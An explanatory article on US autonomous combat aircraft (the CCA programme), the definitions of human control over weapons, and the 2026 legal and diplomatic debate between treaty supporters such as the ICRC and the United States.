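# Human pilots and autonomous combat aircraft: control, accountability and the pilots who train their replacements

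## What autonomous combat aircraft are and how human control over them is described

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed military jet whose onboard software flies it and carries out combat tasks without continuous remote control. A person still gives it general orders, such as to patrol an area or intercept a group of aircraft, and the software works out the flying and much of the tactics. The United States has ordered two designs into production. Turkey and Australia have also fired air-to-air missiles from comparable jets (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

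Air forces want autonomous combat aircraft largely to increase the size of their fleets. Crewed fighters are expensive and slow to build, and commanders can send uncrewed jets into places too dangerous to risk a pilot. People disagree about how much a person must decide before one of these aircraft fires, and about whether fighters will continue to need pilots. Soldiers, engineers and diplomats use the terms in these debates inconsistently, so it helps to define both the aircraft and the terms.

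### Drones, missiles and autonomous aircraft

The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, is a remotely piloted aircraft. A crew in a ground station flies it over a satellite link, watches through its cameras and releases its weapons. Automatic functions can hold its altitude and course, but the crew makes the tactical choices. Without the link, the aircraft can do little more than follow a preset routine.

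With a guided missile, by contrast, a person picks a target and launches, and the missile's seeker and computer steer it the rest of the way. The AIM-120, the radar-guided missile that both new American jets have fired in tests, guides itself without outside input in the last part of its flight. It corrects its course constantly, but it performs only one task and is destroyed in the process.

An autonomous combat aircraft carries such missiles and returns after its mission. Its flight involves choices that a missile's does not: where to search, how to approach, when to break off and, if its makers and commanders allow it, what to shoot at. Most of the controversy is about the choice of target, which some weapons could make before these jets existed. Harpy, an Israeli drone of the early 1990s, could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself. It needed nothing like modern AI to find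 them, because a radar reveals its position by transmitting. Harpy is a loitering munition, in effect a warhead that circles until a target appears, so it has features of both a missile and an aircraft. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis of July 2026, describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

### The American programme

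The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying uncrewed jets to fight under the direction of crewed fighters. In April 2024 the service chose two of five companies to build prototypes, according to the defence news site Army Recognition. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A and Anduril built the YFQ-44A (Y stands for prototype, F for fighter and Q for uncrewed). The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October 2025, according to the makers' dates in AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. The aircraft are now also named Vengeance and Fury, respectively.

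On 17 June 2026 the Air Force announced production contracts for both, four months ahead of schedule. It dropped the Y from the designations to mark the move to production, though later announcements still use it for the test aircraft. The service would not disclose the contracts' value or how many jets each company will build, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the Air Force asked Congress for the first time for money to buy CCA, not only to develop them, according to the same report.

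The planned size of the fleet has changed within the year. In June, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gave a target of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, Trevithick (2026) reported that the nearer target had risen by mid-September to at least 500 by 2032, and that 500 more drones were wanted to succeed the Reaper. According to the government-contracting site ExecutiveGov, the Air Force's October statement keeps the targets of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 overall. Rogoway takes the 500 to be Increment 1 aircraft, meaning the two designs already in production. Other accounts of the plan do not limit the figure to those designs, and a second increment, with possibly quite different aircraft, is in preparation.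 All of these plans depend on funding from Congress.

### Two layers of software

Each jet runs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft in the air and on course by moving the control surfaces and managing the engine, without a person at the controls. Mission autonomy carries out tactical tasks such as intercepting or targeting. If a pilot orders an interception, the mission software works out a heading, a height and a plan of approach, and the flight software flies them. The Air Force has organised its purchasing around the distinction between the two. Shield AI (2026), which sells mission software called Hivemind, contrasts it with a traditional autopilot, which follows a pre-planned route. The company says Hivemind can reroute around a threat, coordinate tactics with other aircraft and respond to unexpected conditions.

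In February 2026 the mission software had two suppliers. Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the defence group RTX, first flew its Sidekick package on the YFQ-42A on 12 February, and Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A on 24 February, as FlightGlobal (2026) reported. At that time the Air Force planned to choose a winner by the end of the year. The June contracts replaced that plan with a wider competition among a six-year pool of six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force intends to name a primary supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives operators a combat capability they find useful, and it can license software from any company in the pool at any time during the six years.

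The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of government-owned technical standards that every supplier must follow, lets the Air Force load one company's mission software onto another company's aircraft and update it without redesigning the jet. The arrangement has a commercial purpose, but it also means that the software handling targets and weapons, which bears most directly on human control, can change while the airframe stays the same.

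### What the fighter pilot sends

A crewed fighter sends tasks to its uncrewed partner and receives sensor data back. FlightGlobal describes the first version of the mission software as limited to that exchange and to air-to-air weapons. Trials with an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, give examples of these tasks. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot over Nevada directed an MQ-20 from a tablet in the cockpit, which Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) called a first for the CCA effort. In another exercise, flown from Edwards Air Force Base in California, the F-22 used a tactical data link to send commands for manoeuvres, waypoints, a combat air patrol (guarding a piece of airspace) and an engagement with an airborne threat, according to Army Recognition.

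The MQ-20 was a stand-in for the CCA prototypes. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that crewed fighters flew alongside both prototypes in the summer of 2026 but did not control them. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A what the Air Force called high-level tactical directives. The jet's software interpreted them and carried them out in real time, with manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot never flew the aircraft directly. The F-22 will also be the first fighter that the Air Force pairs with CCA in service. The October flight showed that a pilot's directives can pass from the cockpit to the mission software and be carried out with one fighter, one uncrewed jet and no live weapons, but it provides little evidence about how well a pilot could direct several such aircraft against a real enemy.

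### The steps of an attack, and who takes them

Military writers call the steps of an attack from the air the kill chain. A sensor *finds* something. A person or a machine *identifies* it as an enemy fighter rather than an airliner or a friendly jet. The aircraft *tracks* it closely enough to guide a missile. The next steps are the *decision* to attack this target with this weapon and the *firing* itself. The last step is an *assessment* of whether the missile hit and whether to shoot again.

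Software can take any of these steps, and one aircraft may have it at some and a person at others. The familiar "loop" terms concern mainly the decision and the firing:

- A human is **in the loop** when the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack.
- A human is **on the loop** when the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- A human is **out of the loop** when the weapon selects and attacks its target with nobody supervising who could stop it.

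None of this establishes whether the pilot or software identified the target. Beyond visual range, opponents appear only on sensors, so a pilot who approves a shot may be relying on a label that software assigned.

American policy instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon with an operator who monitors it and can step in. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. The match is only rough because an operator who selects a target group approves the attack once and can leave the software to arrange the rest.

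The Air Force adds to the confusion by calling the CCA a "semi-autonomous" aircraft. For a jet, the word suggests a machine that flies itself under somebody's direction, but for a weapon it has a narrower meaning that concerns target selection. An aircraft could therefore be semi-autonomous in the first sense but not in the second.

The categories come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This standard covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it cannot require a person to approve each shot. The directive also requires controls that show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching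 functions on and off. A weapon must keep its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else break off or obtain further input from the operator. The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon's surroundings.

Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer another standard, **meaningful human control**, under which a person understands the attack, decides on it and can answer for it afterwards. Just Security finds this phrase as ambiguous as the American one, and neither comes with a test that an engineer could run. But under the American standard, a commander can exercise judgment over the use of force by choosing a weapon, a place and a set of limits hours in advance. Meaningful human control, on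 most readings, ties the person more closely to the particular attack.

### One interception under four arrangements

A hypothetical example shows the differences. An F-22 pilot leads one FQ-44 carrying two missiles. The FQ-44 is patrolling well ahead when its sensors detect two aircraft flying towards the formation. Its software labels both as enemy fighters, and a minute later they come within range of the FQ-44's missiles.

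| Arrangement | Before contact | Software reports two enemy fighters | The fighters come within range | After the first missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop, shot by shot (semi-autonomous) | Pilot orders a patrol | Pilot checks both contacts and selects one | Pilot approves the launch, or nothing fires | Pilot selects the other fighter and approves or refuses a second launch |
| In the loop, one approval for the pair (semi-autonomous) | Pilot orders a patrol | Pilot selects the pair as a target group and approves the attack | Software picks the moment and the first target | Software attacks the other fighter |
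| On the loop (operator-supervised) | Pilot permits attacks on enemy fighters inside a set area | Software selects both while the pilot watches | Software fires unless the pilot stops it | Pilot can still stop the second launch |
| Out of the loop (autonomous) | Commander fixes the area, the hours and the type of target, then sends the aircraft | Software selects both with nobody watching | Software fires | Software decides whether to fire again |

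A person makes a decision in every row, but the rows differ in how much that person knew at the time. The pilot in the loop, who approves each shot, sees two particular aircraft on a display and can consider whether they are behaving like an attack. The commander in the last row made a decision about a type of aircraft before either of these two had appeared. The pilot on the loop has the same display as the pilot in the loop, but the system fires unless the pilot intervenes, so the pilot has to catch a wrong label in time to prevent a launch. The definitions do not address whether human attention is reliable enough to do this within a minute, or within seconds.

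Suppose the enemy jams the data link just after the software reports the contacts. If each shot requires approval, the FQ-44 holds its fire. If the pilot had already approved the pair, the aircraft can go on alone. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, was somewhat like this. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and prioritise targets with onboard vision. With a human on the loop, the outcome depends on whether somebody chose in advance for the aircraft to stop or carry on when it loses the link. If it carries on, the human is out of the loop from the moment the jamming starts.

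The row with one approval for the pair also has a problem. The Pentagon's examples of a specific target group include "a particular flight of enemy aircraft", which fits the two fighters. But fighters under threat split up. If one dives away, the software may lose it for twenty seconds and then find a single aircraft nearby that might be the same one. Just Security raises this problem with tanks that scatter between the approval and the drones' arrival, and finds no clear answer in the policy on whether the original selection still holds. If it doesn't, a weapon that was semi-autonomous when it left its base is now choosing its own target.

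### Why the aircraft alone does not settle the category

The same FQ-44 could operate in all four categories in that table if its mission software supported them. An outside observer couldn't tell the categories apart, because the jets and missiles would be identical. The category depends on what the software permits that day and on the pilot's orders.

Anduril's Altius drones, which are already in use, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. Just Security concludes that the drones could be autonomous weapons but are reportedly operated as semi-autonomous ones. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator conducts its strikes, but a 2021 UN report on its use in Libya led some analysts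 to argue that it had attacked without a data connection to an operator. The maker disputes this.

When the YFQ-44A first fired a missile, in July 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* said that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and reserved the decision to release any weapon to a human operator. Read literally, this policy fits the first row of the table and is stricter than the semi-autonomous category requires. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapon programmes, described the same tests slightly differently. Defence Leaders' *US Air Force Fires Live Missile from Collaborative Combat Aircraft* quotes him as saying that the aircraft can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person approves the launch and the software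 handles the technical steps around it. They are harder to reconcile if the "parameters" are an area and a type of target, because that would fit the third row.

The official commitment governs how the aircraft are used, and a later order or software update could change it. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this by requiring that a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes receive the senior approval generally required for autonomous weapons, whichever mode its operators intend to use. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, so a CCA that carries only sensors has no weapon category until it is armed. The definitions may also change. Just Security reported in July 2026 that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

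## The case for requiring human control over each attack

Directive 3000.09 applies only to the American armed forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Many governments and humanitarian organisations want a treaty, which would bind every state that joined it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral organisation that protects and assists victims of war under the Geneva Conventions, has set out the legal case in detail. Human Rights Watch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2012, also campaign for a treaty. Pope Leo XIV has urged quick action too, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

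These campaigners do not all want a person to approve every shot. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) asks for a treaty that ensures meaningful human control and rejects "the automation of killing". The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states a narrower aim, "not to ban all autonomous weapons" but only to prevent the use of the most unacceptable. In its own *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (March 2024), the ICRC accepts that existing law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon at every stage, but interprets the law as requiring a person to control the weapon's effects in each specific attack.

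The definition of a single attack therefore matters a good deal. The ICRC's fullest legal paper on the subject, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, a commander who sends out an autonomous jet has already launched every attack it will make, and must judge beforehand whether each would be lawful.

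### The moral objection

The ICRC argues in its submission that killing people by a machine process undermines "the human agency of the person using force" and the dignity of the person who dies. A soldier who decides to kill somebody has to face that decision and can refuse to carry it out, but if a weapon picks its own targets, nobody has decided that this particular person should die. The objection about dignity is that the victim dies because sensor readings matched a stored description.

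Both points would hold even for a weapon that never misidentified anyone, so better software wouldn't resolve them. When the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, debated autonomous weapons in 2023, Egypt's representative argued that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In a joint appeal in August 2026, Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They added that responsibility for errors was becoming harder to establish.

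This objection applies only partly to air combat. Beyond visual range, a pilot who approves a missile launch sees a symbol on a display, not the person in the other cockpit. The pilot has still accepted that the enemy crew will probably die, so the point about agency holds. The point about dignity is harder to sustain, because the enemy pilot is only a sensor contact to a human shooter too. If the target is uncrewed, nobody aboard it dies, and neither point applies to the aircraft attacked. Air forces are buying more uncrewed jets, so more of their air combat may involve uncrewed targets.

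### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The ICRC holds that both rules "presuppose context-specific human judgement".

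The ICRC's reasoning starts from objects that are lawful targets only temporarily, such as a hotel while troops are using it or a civilian truck while it carries soldiers to the front. An autonomous weapon recognises a target by a profile, a stored description of features such as shape, heat, speed or radar signature. A profile can't easily capture these temporary changes, and the user who activates the weapon doesn't know which object will match it, or when and where. To stay within the law, the user has to consider every strike the weapon could make throughout its area and period of operation, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits. Georgia Haines, one of its legal advisers, told the American broadcaster NPR that "the risks are incredibly high that there will be a misidentification of a target", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To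 Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

This argument is weakest in fights between military jets. The ICRC lists fighter jets, along with tanks and warships, among objects that are military "by nature". Their status varies little, and sensors can usually tell them from civilian objects more easily than they can other targets. The ICRC also acknowledges that most autonomous weapons now in use operate where civilians are absent, and that a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Opponents of binding limits can reasonably say that an air battle puts few civilians at risk.

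Misidentifying a single airliner can kill more civilians than many ground attacks do. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and killed 269 people. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and killed 290. Airliners may also keep flying over a ground war, as Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 did in 2014 when a surface-to-air missile destroyed it over eastern Ukraine with 298 people aboard.

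People fired in all three cases, however, and the Soviet pilot had the airliner in sight. The cases undermine the claim that the sky is empty of civilians, but they don't show that a human would identify aircraft better than software. The better argument for human control is that a mistake in a target profile could recur on every jet that carries the software. Some profiles will also be difficult to write. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft, for example, is a modified Boeing 737, so an enemy targeting it would need a profile that excluded ordinary 737s.

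### Holding fire

A person ordered to attack may notice that the order no longer fits the situation. The law requires attackers to call off or pause an attack, if they feasibly can, when they learn that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC concludes that instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution on their own. It adds that the law may require an attacker to use another available weapon if that weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm.

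The same problem arises with enemies who stop fighting. Soldiers gain legal protection as soon as they surrender or their wounds leave them defenceless, which can happen within seconds. There is no single agreed signal for surrender. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, while others take it as a request to talk. The ICRC says a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it.

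Pilots can change sides or lose the ability to fight. In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko defected by flying his MiG-25 to Japan. A fast military jet heading for a defended coast could match an attacker's profile exactly. Programmers could tell an autonomous aircraft's software to look for signals such as lowered landing gear or a radio call, but a frightened defector may use none of them. A person told by intelligence officers that a defection was likely could make sense of odd behaviour that the software had no rule for.

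A pilot may spare a damaged enemy aircraft that the law allows him to attack. In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler flew up beside a crippled American bomber and, by his later account, saw its wounded crew through the holes in the fuselage. He escorted it towards the sea and let it go. The law protects crew who bail out of an aircraft in distress, but a damaged warplane flying home generally remains a lawful target because it can fight again. Software that followed the law perfectly could therefore have destroyed the bomber.

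Stigler, however, was flying a few metres away. A modern pilot fifty kilometres from the target would have its speed, height and heading, perhaps some radio traffic, and little else to suggest that the crew were hurt. The pilot would also need time to act on that suspicion, and whether a supervisor can do so within seconds would have to be tested. The ability to hold fire is a good reason to keep a person in the decision when that person has information the software lacks, but a weaker one when both rely on the same sensor track.

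### Software whose behaviour the user cannot predict

The ICRC also argues that users can't direct a weapon at a lawful target if they can't understand, predict or explain how the weapon behaves. It calls such use "tantamount to blind firing". Machine learning can produce software whose workings even its makers can't understand. If the software keeps learning after activation, its behaviour may change during the attack. Large swarms may behave in ways that nobody can foresee from the design of a single member. An enemy will jam and deceive the weapon's sensors, so the weapon is less reliable in war than in peacetime tests.

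Lawyers are supposed to examine these problems before a weapon enters service. States that belong to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, and the ICRC holds that a modified weapon needs another review if the change affects its function. The US Air Force intends to replace and update the mission software on its CCA jets. In the ICRC's view, an update to how the jet selects targets would require another review even if the aircraft looked the same.

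A combat jet could fly unpredictably and still choose its targets predictably. Trial-and-error training may produce manoeuvres that no programmer wrote, but the ICRC's draft treaty text particularly emphasises knowing what will trigger the use of force. If the missiles fire only when a short, testable list of conditions is met, a surprising turn need not make the attack unlawful. But if an opaque neural network labels contacts as friend or enemy, the choice of target becomes unpredictable too. Freezing the software before take-off prevents it from learning during an attack but does not make it easier to explain.

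New software could also bring new kinds of target. The first version of the American mission software handles only air-to-air weapons, but the airframe does not permanently limit the jets to that role. Judgements about temporary military use and nearby civilians are much harder when the targets are trucks, buildings or people on the ground. The ICRC warns that armed forces are already using autonomous weapons against a wider range of targets and in more situations. Supporters of a treaty can therefore accept that air combat is a relatively easy case and still want limits that would apply if the same jets began attacking targets on the ground.

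### What the ICRC would ban and restrict

The ICRC proposes two bans in its submission. The first covers autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and limit. The second covers anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. States could not develop, produce, keep, transfer or use either kind. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions. A 1997 treaty set a precedent by banning anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

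If the FQ-44 in the earlier example with two enemy fighters attacks only military aircraft, and the pilot selects and approves each target, the jet is not being used as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition excludes software that only navigates or locks on to a target a person has already chosen. The ICRC also suggests that a treaty could exempt weapons from the restrictions when their users do not use the autonomous functions. Directive 3000.09 is stricter, since its approval rule also covers unused autonomous modes. The Air Force's stated policy on weapon release would keep its CCA outside the ICRC's restrictions.

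If the FQ-44 selects its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, whether or not a pilot supervises it. The proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably not cover it, because its target profile describes an aircraft, and the ICRC classes fighter jets as objects even though a person usually sits inside them. The moral objection to killing by machine process still seems to apply to the pilot of a targeted jet. The ICRC's legal reason for treating people and objects differently is that a person's status can change in seconds, while a fighter jet's rarely does.

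The ban on unpredictable weapons is the more serious obstacle, and whether it covered the jet would depend on the software that identifies targets. If the jet were allowed, the restrictions would apply roughly as follows.

| ICRC restriction | Effect on the FQ-44 |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | It could attack fighters but not an airliner carrying troops |
| Limits on place, time and situation | It would patrol a defined area for a set period, away from civilian traffic |
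| A limit on the number of engagements | It could make a fixed number of attacks before needing new orders |
| Human supervision and timely intervention, as far as feasible | A pilot would need a working link and enough time to stop an attack |
| Automatic deactivation if nobody can intervene | It would disable its weapons and could fly home once its military purpose had ended |

The last two rows would allow an attack that nobody is supervising. The ICRC would require supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible", and its draft has separate rules for weapons that don't let a user step in. A predictable jet could therefore attack enemy fighters by itself for a limited time in cleared airspace. For this kind of aircraft, the ICRC's proposal is more permissive than the Air Force's current policy, but a treaty would also bind any adversary that joined it.

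### The vote and the treaty talks of 2026

Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention dates from 1980, has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Supporters often cite its protocol on blinding lasers, which banned those weapons before their use became widespread. The ICRC thinks all states were able to comply because nobody had yet fielded the lasers. The precedent is therefore stronger for autonomous weapons that target people than for those that attack missiles and radars, because armed forces already use the second kind.

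The number of states ready to negotiate on the existing draft rose from 42 in September 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) to more than 70 by August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The convention's group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. The group agreed on elements for a possible instrument but left open whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

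On 29 October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The committee approved its earlier resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States neither opposed it nor abstained. The 2023 text mainly asked for states' views and a report, so the two votes measure support for different things. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this position deliberately ambiguous.

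The convention's review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pressed for quick adoption of binding rules, against opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to non-binding guidelines. IBTimes UK reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding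 that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

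A binding protocol would again need consensus, so any member of the convention that voted against the October resolution could veto it. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The ICRC says the mine treaty has greatly reduced the number of victims, but that the mines persist because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do.

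## The case for letting aircraft fire within limits set by a commander

The United States opposes a binding treaty. It argues that a commander can exercise judgement before the aircraft takes off, not that machines should take over responsibility for killing. The commander chooses the mission, the area, the type of target, the time limit and the rules of engagement, which tell forces when and against whom they may use force. An order for the FQ-44 in the earlier example might permit attacks on two types of enemy fighter, inside a block of airspace closed to civilian traffic, between two and four in the morning. On this view, any attack the software makes within those limits carries out a decision the commander has already made.

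Diplomats commonly distinguish three ways to control an autonomous weapon, according to *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. People can set the weapon's parameters, restrict the environment in which it operates, or interact with it during use. The order above uses the first two and doesn't require anyone to interact with the jet in flight. Most of the dispute is about whether those two provide enough control.

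The United States made the case at length in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the talks in Geneva. The paper distinguishes judgement over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike has full control but exercises little judgement. Automation can also give an operator more time to understand the wider situation. American policy requires human judgement, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

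The officials cite the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as an example of software that serves human intentions by taking control away. It takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger passes. The example is convenient because pilots almost never intend to hit the ground. A commander's intentions about a particular radar contact may be much harder to infer.

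### Speed

Two fighters flying towards each other at roughly the speed of sound get about six kilometres closer in ten seconds, and their missiles travel several times faster. A pilot who needs those ten seconds to read a display and approve a shot may be too late, particularly if several uncrewed jets need approval at once. Navies and air defence units accepted this reasoning long ago for incoming missiles. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can find and fire at missiles by itself, and the United States argues that no human gunner could match its speed and accuracy. The United States also expects engineers to produce more weapons for which less human involvement is appropriate.

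Critics reply that speed also leaves less time to catch a mistake. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, they warned that AI targeting could move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Missile defence is also an imperfect precedent, because an incoming missile has nobody aboard and the defender can't choose when the engagement starts. Even in missile defence, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. The American working paper attributes many such failures to operator error and recommends better training.

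Supporters of limits set in advance can answer that a hurried approval adds little protection. Israeli operators in Gaza often spent about twenty seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed, and frequently did little more than approve it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). A commander with an hour to plan might judge better than an operator with twenty seconds in combat. The article's conclusion is less favourable to the American position. It warns that a flexible standard of "appropriate" judgement can shrink to nominal oversight under pressure, and calls for safeguards such as minimum review protocols.

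The argument from speed is strongest when an aircraft is defending itself or fighting at close range. It is weaker for a first shot at long range, where the attacker may have tracked the target for minutes and often has time to wait for a human decision.

### Jamming

If an aircraft needs approval for every shot, the enemy can disarm it by jamming its data link, without having to shoot it down. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, calls this link "the tether" in *Defining Autonomy* (2026). Terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can also cut it. CSIS also argues for keeping people away from the front. When the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026, the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft.

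The CCA depends less on a fragile link than many drones do, because a fighter flying nearby can use a short, direct radio link, which is generally harder to jam than a long one through a satellite. A more serious objection is that an enemy able to jam the link may also be able to deceive the aircraft's sensors or navigation, so the aircraft would be choosing targets alone when its information was least reliable.

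A commander could meet part of this objection by narrowing the jet's permissions when it loses contact. The jet might finish an attack that a pilot had already approved, defend itself against missiles, and otherwise fly home. Enemy jamming would still prevent new attacks, but it would not make the jet useless. Supporters of wider permissions have to show that the extra attacks are worth the risk of fighting on with possibly corrupted data.

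Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two cases from 2026 in which small drones in Ukraine reportedly attacked without a link to an operator. In June, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that drones cut off from communications had used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found a computer chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had guided itself. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side, and none of the drones resembles a fighter jet. If the accounts are accurate, software can keep a weapon attacking after it loses contact with its operator, but the attacks may kill civilians.

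### Rivals who do not wait

The third argument is that an air force that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. The Lieber Institute reports that American delegates at the Geneva talks regularly say fixed standards of control would handicap their forces against adversaries without such limits. CSIS writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from each engagement in Ukraine. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and said that war was changing faster than the process to support it, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

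The evidence for the argument about rivals is not entirely clear. CSIS says both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Its main example is the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly choose and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control, according to Just Security. The V2U attacks targets on the ground, so it is weak evidence that Russian or Chinese jets will fire at other aircraft without approval. An air force whose jets fire without approval may also shoot down more of its own aircraft.

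Every government can make the argument from competition about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none gains a lasting advantage. Treaty supporters propose to prevent this by binding all sides. But inspectors would need access to the software to check compliance, since examining the airframe would not be enough, and the owner could replace that software the next day. A government that doubts its rival's promise therefore has a reason to develop and test a mode that needs no approval. It has less reason to use that mode first, and could require approval in ordinary operations while keeping the other mode in reserve. Competition is therefore a stronger reason to build the capability than to authorise its use.

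### What existing law requires

The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) says the law of war provides "a robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons. The law restricts what people may attack and how much harm they may cause to civilians, but none of its rules expressly requires a person to approve a weapon's release at the moment of firing. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States repeated its view that legality depends on how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do.

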